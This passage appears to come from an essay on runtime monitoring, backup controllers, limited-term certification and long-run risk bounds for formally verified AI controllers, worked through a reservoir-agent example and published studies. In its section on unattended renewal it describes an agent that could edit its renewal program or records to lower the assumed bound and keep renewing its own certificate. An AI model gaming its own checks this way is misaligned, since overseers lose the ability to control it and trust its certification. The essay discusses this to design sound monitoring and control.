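Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, add theorems about what the backup can achieve after a failed check. If the agent issues a bad command, the backup can replace it before the gate moves and so preserve the invariant. If the river behaves in a way the model doesn't allow, the monitor detects this only after the water has arrived. The theorem for this case shows that the backup would have preserved the invariant if it had taken over in the last state that passed. But the paper notes that in physical systems "there is no way of reverting time", so the reservoir can't return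 to that state.

### Noisy sensors

The 2016 theorem assumes that the monitor receives true values. The 2018 extension allows each reading r to be wrong by up to Δ. Its monitor tests whether there are two possible true levels, one within Δ of each reading, that a step of the model connects. Since the agent removes a tenth of the reading, the reservoir's check becomes

|r⁺ − 0.9r| ≤ 0.06 + 2Δ.

A sensor accurate to one centimetre raises the alarm threshold to eight centimetres. A true inflow of ten centimetres can then go undetected if the errors in both readings make it appear smaller.

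A pass still guarantees that the true level satisfies the invariant, provided that the sensor's error never exceeds Δ and the controller leaves enough room for that error. This means that if every level within Δ of the present reading satisfies the invariant, the same must hold for the next reading. At the reservoir, the present reading can be at most 1 − Δ, so the highest level within Δ of the next reading is

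0.9(1 − Δ) + 0.06 + 3Δ = 0.96 + 2.1Δ.

This is within the metre only if Δ is at most 1.9 centimetres. The proof tolerates an error of 40 centimetres, but the monitor needs a much more accurate sensor because it has to infer the true level from readings that contain the whole error.

Checking readings in pairs also lets small discrepancies add up. After n steps that all pass, the true value can be as much as 2Δ(n + 1) away from what the modelled changes predict. For the one-centimetre sensor, that is half a metre after a day. Mitsch and Platzer solve this with a rolling estimate, which tracks the range of true values that fit all the readings so far.

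Suppose the level starts on target, the river adds eight centimetres every hour, and the sensor reads exactly right. Every pair of readings passes, but the rolling estimate raises an alarm in the second hour. The first new reading, 8 centimetres above target, fits the model only if the true level is 7. From 7, the model allows a level of at most 12.2 centimetres an hour later. The sensor reads 15.2, and the 3-centimetre gap is three times its permitted error.

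Mitsch and Platzer also tested their monitors in simulations. With perfect sensors, the monitors classified every step correctly. For a water tank with a noisy sensor, about 6% of the steps that passed were deviations. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees only that the invariant holds after a pass, not that the monitor catches every deviation.

### Switching while the state is recoverable

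An alarm is useful only if the backup can still keep the system safe when it takes over. The Simplex architecture is built around this condition, combining a capable controller that nobody has fully verified, a simple backup with a proof, and a switch between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, October 2026) sets out a research agenda that uses Simplex as its runtime layer. The paper describes Simplex as separating a controller's capability from its authority to act. The backup may do the job badly, for instance by braking or hovering, as long as people can prove what it does.

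As with the stopping procedure, the proof relies on recoverable states, here those from which the backup can keep the system safe. It has two parts:

- Backup: every recoverable state is safe, and while the backup is in control, every step from a recoverable state leads to another.
- Switch: the agent may act only if every possible next state is recoverable. Otherwise the backup acts.

"The present state is recoverable" is then an inductive invariant, whatever the agent tries to do. But both parts need a world model, and a model that suits the agent may be too narrow for the backup. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm because the river has added 20 centimetres to the water level in an hour. A backup that uses the same gate can't offset such inflows for long, because the gate can change the level by only 10 centimetres.

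The backup therefore needs stronger equipment and a proof that allows for worse weather. Suppose the dam has an emergency spillway that can lower the level by 25 centimetres an hour but wastes water. For the upper limit, the builders can then allow for inflows of up to 20 centimetres an hour. The agent may choose a change u only if

x + u + 0.20 ≤ 1,

and otherwise the spillway lowers the water to 0.80 metres or less before the inflow is added. In both cases the level is at most one metre an hour later, so the condition x ≤ 1 is inductive under the wider model. The agent's usual rule passes this test only up to 88 centimetres above target, so the town pays for the wider guarantee with some of its storage.

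More complicated systems may not have such a simple formula for the switch. Zheng and colleagues describe methods that compute the possible future states while the system runs, within the time available for each decision. RusTReach, for example, combines this computation with a learned navigation policy.

### Slow drift and sudden inflow

In the earlier example of storms that grow by 3% a year, the largest hourly disturbance takes about 17 years to rise from six centimetres to the step check's limit of ten. The first full-strength storm after the start triggers the model monitor, so the alarm can come about 17 years before a disturbance exceeds that limit.

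The warning may come later, because a monitor detects a heavier storm only when it arrives. If a full-strength storm comes once every five years on average, the average warning time shrinks to about 12 years, and there is a 3% chance that no such storm comes in the 17 years.

If the first alarm permanently took the agent out of service, the town would lose it much earlier than necessary. The builders can instead set the monitor to send a warning at six centimetres and switch to the backup only at ten, because the proof holds for both figures. Mitsch and Platzer similarly recommend including expected disturbances in the model, so that only unexpected ones trigger the backup. They regard frequent alarms as a sign that the model needs revision.

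A sudden change can leave no warning time at all. Suppose a planner likes to keep the reservoir nearly full, and the level is at x = 0.96 when the river adds 20 centimetres in one hour. The agent removes a tenth of the deviation as usual, so

x⁺ = 0.9 × 0.96 + 0.20 = 1.064.

By the time a reading reveals the unusual inflow, the water is already over the limit. The model monitor can't prevent this at any threshold, because every earlier step was normal. The spillway rule, which is a prediction monitor, would have prevented it because the spillway would already have been open at 0.96. The rule works only because the builders allowed for 20 centimetres in advance.

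Switching can also take longer than an hour, for instance if the monitor waits for several readings to rule out a sensor error. If the inflow stays at 20 centimetres and the agent remains in control for d hours, the level at the start must satisfy

0.9ᵈx + 2(1 − 0.9ᵈ) ≤ 1.

A three-hour delay is safe only if the level starts no more than 62 centimetres above target, and a six-hour delay only if it starts no more than 11 centimetres above. A seven-hour delay is too long even if the level starts exactly on target. If the agent follows its usual rule and has met only permitted inflows, the level stays below 60 centimetres, so the agent could tolerate a delay of three hours but not four.

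### What monitors miss

A model monitor compares only the variables in the model. If the river's limit depends on soil moisture but the model omits it, every check passes until the ground is soaked and a large inflow arrives. Zheng and colleagues note that some verified properties depend on hidden physical states, future behaviour or other information that a monitor doesn't have, and that others take too long to evaluate.

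A slowly drifting sensor can go completely undetected, because its readings still fit the model. The 2018 theorem doesn't help, because it assumes the sensor stays within its stated error.

A worn gate is hard to detect when the water is near its target level. If the gate has lost half its effect, the monitor overestimates the disturbance by half a centimetre when the water is 10 centimetres above target, but by 4.5 centimetres when it is 90 centimetres above. The monitor is therefore most likely to detect the wear during a flood. The builders can find it earlier if the agent occasionally makes a large test movement of the gate in dry weather. They should also test the spillway, because a backup left idle for 20 years may have rusted shut, and checks on the agent would not reveal that.

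Some faults disable the agent and its protection together. If the agent, monitor and backup all use one level sensor, a wrong reading affects all three. They can also share a power supply, or a programming error like the one in both the active and standby units on Ariane 5. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) use three theorem provers to produce executable controllers and monitors with proofs, which reduces the risk of programming errors. They tested the result on ordinary robot hardware. A faulty processor could still run the verified monitor wrongly.

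In some environments the backup has no safe action. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2017), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, explain that stopping can be unsafe for a robot, because it may stop where an approaching vehicle no longer has room to avoid it. They prove a stronger property, under which the robot also leaves others enough room to manoeuvre. This requires assumptions about how well the others can brake, and even then another driver could deliberately hit the stopped robot. If the reservoir's level is already high, freezing the gate is safe for a few hours at most.

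A further difficulty with language-model agents is that the people building their monitors often have no proved model from which to derive a check. The learned probabilities in *ProbGuard* can give earlier warning than a check of the present step, but they don't guarantee safety if the agent starts to behave differently from the runs they were learned from. Zheng and colleagues likewise count alarm thresholds set by testing as evidence about a system, not as formal guarantees.

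### Guarantees for short periods

Monitors are also part of the dispute about Guaranteed Safe AI, especially about Dickson's view that guarantees will cover only short periods. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) points to self-driving cars, which have attracted heavy investment but have no formal guarantee against crashing. He also cites a 2022 simulation, among the most advanced of its time, that covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell.

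The simulation is weak evidence about invariants. Simulating each extra minute takes more computing, and errors can accumulate. A step check covers any number of steps without having to predict events. Dickson's objection applies more strongly to the world model, whose limit on the river may not hold for 30 years.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that the achievable time horizon is an open question, but argues that even short guarantees would be useful. One option in the original proposal is to deploy an AI system for a limited term. At the end of the term, the system shuts down or changes to a safe mode unless it has passed verification for another. Shorter terms make each verification easier but require verification more often.

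Suppose the builders know that storms grow by 3% a year, and they certify the agent for five years at a time. The largest disturbance is 7.0 centimetres at the end of the first term, 8.1 at the end of the second and 9.3 at the end of the third. It would reach 10.8 by the end of the fourth, so the agent has to stop after 15 years. With one-year terms, it could run for 17 years, but the builders would have to verify it 17 times instead of three.

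The post's other option is black-box Simplex. The verifier checks at least two steps ahead that the system will still be in a state from which the backup can recover, rather than showing that the advanced controller will always be safe. If the check fails, the backup takes over at the next step, before the system leaves the recoverable states.

This shows that short guarantees can be useful, since it lets people use a controller whose long-term behaviour they can't predict. It still needs a long-term guarantee, because a state counts as recoverable only if the backup can keep the system safe from then on, or until help arrives. Limited terms likewise depend on a safe mode that stays safe after the agent has stopped. Both therefore need an invariant for the simpler system, and a world model that holds for as long as that system may be in control.

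### Renewal when nobody is overseeing the agent

A program could renew the reservoir agent's certificate without human help. It could take the largest hourly disturbance on record as the new bound, repeat the step check and extend the agent's term if the check passed. The calculation is trivial, but the program can't verify that the bound will hold for the next term.

Suppose the climate is stable and the builders start with 40 years of records. The chance that a new record falls within the first five-year term is 5/45, or 11%, compared with 43% for a single 30-year term. But if the program updates the bound at every renewal, the chance of getting through all six terms without exceeding the current bound is

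40/45 × 45/50 × 50/55 × 55/60 × 60/65 × 65/70 = 40/70.

The chance of exceeding the bound at some point is still 43%. Renewal limits how long the agent can keep running after the records contradict the bound, but it doesn't make exceeding the bound less likely.

The program also needs evidence from outside the agent's control loop. If the level sensor has drifted, the records still look normal, and without an overseer nobody reads the marked post in the water. The builders could install a second sensor that works on a different principle, but it may also fail within 30 years. They must also keep the agent from changing the program or its records, because an agent that could lower the assumed bound could renew its certificate indefinitely.

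Zheng and colleagues argue that certifying a learned system once, before deployment, is a poor fit because the system and its surroundings change. They propose continuous assurance cases, which link each safety claim to its evidence and assumptions so that new data can strengthen or invalidate the claim. For example, a change in the weather might invalidate the tests behind an alarm threshold without making the reservoir unsafe. But they treat this as a research problem, and they expect human operators to see why the system intervened and which assumption failed.

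When there are no operators, a refused renewal has to automatically trigger a mode that is safe without further decisions. At the dam, this could mean relying on a fixed overflow channel with no moving parts. If the channel is wide enough and stays clear of debris, it protects the dam from high water, but it can't keep the town's intake from running dry in a drought. If the program refuses renewal in year 15 and nobody comes, the channel has to work for the remaining 15 years, three times as long as any term for which the builders certified the agent.

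## How much confidence a proof supports over decades

The town accepts at most a 1% chance that the reservoir agent fails in 30 years. A proof alone doesn't guarantee that the risk is this low, because the proof may contain a mistake and its assumptions may stop being true. If the builders can estimate both probabilities, they can calculate an upper limit on the total risk.

### A bound with two terms

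Let F be the event that the proof or the specification is wrong. The proof is wrong if, for example, a bug in the checker let a false step through. The specification is wrong if it permits something the town would call a disaster. Let A(T) be the event that some assumption about the river, the equipment or the code fails at any moment up to time T. If neither event happens, the induction applies and the reservoir is safe until T. A disaster therefore requires at least one of them, so

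P(disaster by T) ≤ P(F) + P(A(T)).

The first term doesn't depend on T, because the proof is either right or wrong when the builders finish it. The second never decreases as T increases, since an assumption that fails in year 5 has also failed by year 30. If the town builds houses on the shore in year 12 and the metre limit becomes too loose, that counts as a failed assumption. If the model includes random disturbances, so that the proof only bounds a probability, that bound becomes a third term.

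Suppose there is a 1% chance that the proof or specification is wrong, and a 0.5% chance each year that an assumption fails. The chance that an assumption fails within 30 years is 1 − 0.995³⁰, or 14%, so the chance that either problem occurs is at most 15%. If a monitor and a backup controller make 90% of assumption failures harmless, the yearly chance of a harmful one falls to 0.05%, and the 30-year bound falls to 2.5%.

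| Horizon | Proof or specification wrong | Bound without a monitor | Bound with a monitor and backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1% | 1.5% | 1.05% |
| 10 years | 1% | 5.9% | 1.5% |
| 30 years | 1% | 15% | 2.5% |
| 100 years | 1% | 40% | 5.9% |

With these figures, a flawless proof would reduce the 30-year bound only from 15% to 14%, so the builders should work on the monitor first. Even with the monitor, they would miss the town's target. They could meet it by reducing the first term to 0.5% and the frequency of harmful failures to one in 6,000 years.

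The two terms can be added whether or not F and A(T) are independent. If they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 14.8%, so the sum is only slightly too high.

The 14% is right only if the chance of a failure stays at 0.5% in every year that begins with all assumptions intact. If the chance starts at 0.5% but grows by 5% a year as the equipment ages, the second term doubles to 28%.

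The monitor's figure assumes that it catches the same share of failures every year, that one failure doesn't affect its chance of catching the next, and that someone restores the broken assumption after each harmless failure. It also assumes that the monitor usually keeps working when something else fails. If one failure in five also disables the monitor, for instance because the monitor and the failed component share a sensor, only 72% of failures are harmless and the bound rises to 5.1%.

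The bound can also be much higher than the true risk, because a broken assumption often does no damage and a flawed proof may still have a true conclusion.

### Software that may be perfect

P(F) is the probability that a fault exists at all, which engineers have less practice estimating than a failure rate. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call software perfect if it will never fail in a critical way, however long it operates. They avoid the word "correct" because a program can be correct relative to a specification that is wrong. To interpret the probability of imperfection, they suggest imagining all the programs that the same development process might have produced and taking the share that have a critical fault.

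Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its protection system has two channels, either of which can shut the reactor down. The main channel has about 100,000 lines of code and was required to fail on no more than one in 1,000 demands, meaning occasions when the reactor must shut down. The second channel is hard-wired and so simple that it may have no design faults.

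Let p be the probability that the main channel fails on a given demand, and q the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume, pessimistically, that an imperfect simple channel fails whenever the main one does. The system then fails on a given demand with probability at most

p × q.

Multiplying the failure probabilities of two channels is usually a mistake, because a demand that is hard for one is often hard for the other. Multiplication is valid here because imperfection is a property of the whole channel. If p and q are known, the main channel's failure on one demand gives no further information about whether the simple channel has a fault.

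The designers of both channels may still share a misunderstanding about what the system should do. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for such common causes. With C = 10⁻⁵, p = 10⁻³ and q = 10⁻², the bound is 2 × 10⁻⁵. They consider values of q between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for thoroughly verified software, so the 1% in the reservoir illustration is at the cautious end. But they concede that nobody has experience in assessing such probabilities. Better channels also can't reduce the bound below C. If p and q were both 10⁻⁴, their product would be 10⁻⁸, but the bound would still be about 10⁻⁵.

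Littlewood and Rushby consider single demands, but the idea is even more useful over a long service life. Suppose the reservoir's unproved planner chooses a dangerous gate command once in 1,000 hours, and the filter that checks its commands has a 1% chance of being imperfect. In any given hour, a dangerous command gets through with probability at most 10⁻⁵. The chance that one ever gets through is at most 1%, however long the agent runs, because none can get through unless the filter is imperfect. If 10⁻⁵ per hour were an ordinary failure rate, the chance of at least one getting through in 30 years would be 93%.

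A monitor with a valid proof that it follows its rule can still do harm if its designers gave it the wrong rule. Littlewood and Rushby describe an American Airlines flight of May 1997 on which a monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as faulty data because they were assumed to be impossible. The aircraft had stalled and was rolling that fast. The monitor triggered an automatic reset, and the cockpit displays went blank while the pilots were trying to recover.

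### A floor under long-run survival

With a constant failure rate λ above zero, a program's chance of surviving until time T is e^(−λT), which falls towards zero as T grows. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) show in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* that if a program has a nonzero probability P of being fault-free, its chance of surviving never falls below P, because a fault-free program never fails.

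Suppose a system must handle 10,000 independent demands in its lifetime. To be 90% sure that it will handle them all without failing, engineers could show that it fails on at most one demand in 100,000. Or they could show that it is fault-free with probability 90%, which would give the same confidence for a million demands.

A high P may not satisfy a regulator. Strigini and Povyakalo consider aircraft software that is 90% likely to be fault-free but would fail on 1% of flights if it had a fault. They expect people to find that unacceptable and to ask for evidence that failures would be rare even if the software were faulty.

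Failure-free operation can provide this evidence. Suppose the reservoir agent's software completes a one-year trial, and let s be the probability that a faulty version would survive a year. The probability that the software survives the next 29 years as well is

(P + (1 − P)s³⁰) / (P + (1 − P)s).

Nobody knows s, so Strigini and Povyakalo use the value that makes the result lowest. They prove that no other belief about how often a faulty version fails gives a lower result. If the builders think the software is 50% likely to be fault-free, the chance of surviving the next 29 years is at least 54%. If they think it is 99% likely, the chance is at least 99.1%. The observer who relied on the one-year trial alone gave the agent a one in 30 chance. Almost all the confidence comes from P, and so from the proof and whatever else supports P.

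The worst-case calculation is needed because an assumption that looks cautious can produce overconfidence. Suppose an assessor assumes that, if the software has a fault, every failure probability is equally likely. Faulty software would then fail on half of all demands on average, which seems very pessimistic. But under this assumption, a few successes are enough to convince the assessor there is no fault.

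A single failure caused by a fault reduces P to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as an advantage, because engineers usually react to such a failure by withdrawing the product and repairing it, which creates a new product with its own P. At an unattended dam, nobody is there to withdraw and repair the product.

The floor applies only while the program faces the kinds of demand the claim covers, so it doesn't protect the reservoir if the river changes. But some assumptions about the world also hold either permanently or not at all. If the builders derive the maximum inflow from the width of a rock tunnel, most of the risk is that they miscalculated, and this risk doesn't grow with time. Replacing a limit taken from weather records with one like this slows the growth of the second term.

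### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports a search for faults in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes that keep copies of data on several computers. All three already had machine-checked proofs covering the protocols the computers use to coordinate.

The researchers read the code and documentation, listed assumptions that might be false, and wrote tests for them. They also built a tool that duplicated and reordered network messages, interrupted disk writes and produced false system errors. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the others. The search lasted more than eight months and specifically included protocol bugs.

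They found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols:

- Connecting code: Eleven were in the layer that links the proved program to the network, the disk and the operating system. Nine of these made servers crash or hang. For example, Verdi cleared its old saved copy of the data before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data.
- Specifications: Two were in what the proofs set out to show. IronFleet's specification didn't require each request to take effect exactly once. The researchers changed seven lines to switch off the code that removes duplicate requests, and the program still passed. IronFleet's developers knew of the omission and didn't consider it a bug.
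- Verification tools: Three were in the software that ran the proofs. IronFleet's package contained incompatible files that made the prover crash. A second bug then caused another tool to report that any program had passed, even one that asserted something false.

One of the 11 bugs resembles the Boeing counter fault. A function generated from proved code ran out of memory when a recovering server was more than 500,000 requests behind the others. The proof didn't cover the function's memory use, and a server would not have fallen that far behind in a short test.

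The bugs in specifications and tools belong to the first term of the bound. Most of the 11 bugs in the connecting code belong to the second, because the proofs assumed that this code worked. These assumptions were false from the first day, so a yearly failure rate doesn't account for them. If the reservoir's builders add a 5% chance that some assumption is false at the start, their 30-year bound without a monitor rises from 15% to 19%.

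The absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is encouraging, because protocol bugs made up 12 of 555 sampled bugs reported over one year in four widely used unverified systems. Fonseca and colleagues explain that a proved component can fail only if the programmers make a mistake and the specification or verifier has a matching fault that hides it. If there is a 20% chance of a mistake in the code and a 5% chance that the proof would miss it, the chance of a hidden fault is 1%. Matching faults are more likely when one person writes both the code and the specification and misunderstands the requirement.

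The study covers only three prototypes, so it can't show how often proved software fails in service. Fonseca and colleagues also warn against comparing total bug counts, because the unverified systems are larger and have far more users. They excluded faults in the hardware, the operating system and the core of the verifiers. In a mailing-list post, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) objects that the proper comparison is with systems checked by other methods using the same resources.

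Studies of this kind are rare. Fonseca and colleagues knew of only one earlier study of a verified program, in which researchers tested 11 compilers and found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in the verified compiler CompCert. More recently, Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* discusses bugs in programs based on Raft, the protocol that Verdi uses. Those programs have a formally specified design but no proof of the code itself, so their bugs are evidence about a different problem.

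### Line 14 of the Paris Métro

The driverless Line 14 opened in October 1998 and provides a much longer service record. Its operator, RATP, required the supplier, Matra Transport International, to develop the train-protection software with the B method. Such software, for example, triggers the emergency brake if a train goes too fast. In B, engineers describe each component in logic and set theory and prove an inductive invariant for it. They then rewrite the description step by step until it is close to program code, and prove that each version agrees with the one before.

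For Line 14, engineers wrote more than 110,000 lines of B, from which they generated 86,000 lines of Ada. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (2020) reports that nobody detected a bug after the proof was complete, either in later tests or in service. The software was still at version 1.0 in 2007, according to *Formal Methods in Safety Critical Railway Systems* (2023). In *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP* (2016), RATP's Bonvoisin adds that it had never needed modification.

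These claims come from the operator and from the company that makes the B tools, so they aren't independent. They also cover only detected faults, and a fault in protection software may stay hidden until a rare dangerous situation occurs. The record of unchanged software covers 18 years. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) says that software "initially developed using the B formal method" protects the extended line. That wording doesn't show how much of the original code remains.

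Eighteen failure-free years on one line are weak statistical evidence by themselves. An observer with no prior knowledge would give the software a 37.5% chance of running another 30 years without failure. If the observer had started out 90% confident that the software was fault-free, that chance would be at least 96%.

The record does show that a large program proved this way can work in a real environment for many years, so its specification and assumptions must have been good enough. The assumptions are easier to keep true on a metro, because the operator controls the trains and track and employs people to maintain them. Engineers also used a method of computation that detects processor errors. By contrast, the reservoir agent has to deal with a river, and nobody maintains its equipment.

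Line 14 alone can't show how much of its success came from the proof, because the software was also tested extensively. RATP's other projects provide better evidence. In the 1980s, its first software-based train control system, SACEM, passed validation but behaved unsafely in track tests. Experts used handwritten proofs to find and fix safety bugs that the test campaigns had missed, and Bonvoisin reports no unsafe behaviour in the following 26 years. From 2010, RATP applied proof to software that suppliers had developed and validated by their own methods. Bonvoisin says that each time, the proof revealed unsafe bugs that validation had missed, but he doesn't say how many. He reports that the first use of this approach took about as much effort as conventional validation, and that using proof instead of validation tests cut RATP's total validation work by roughly 25%. This evidence is close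 to the comparison Jones asks for, although it comes from a company that promotes the method.

To estimate P for a new product, engineers would need the records of many similar products. Leuschel (2024) reports in *Programming in B* that about 100 metro lines use an Alstom train-control product whose code comes from B models. But these installations share the product's design faults, so they don't count as 100 separate products. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the products from a process are faulty, engineers would need 299 independent products without a fault, by the same calculation that required 299 copies of the agent for the 30-year test. They also can't be certain that a product is fault-free just because it has run for a long time without failing.

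Strigini and Povyakalo acknowledge that the evidence needed to support such estimates is not widely available. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby (2014) proposed an experiment to test whether assessors' confidence that software has no faults can predict how long it runs without failing.
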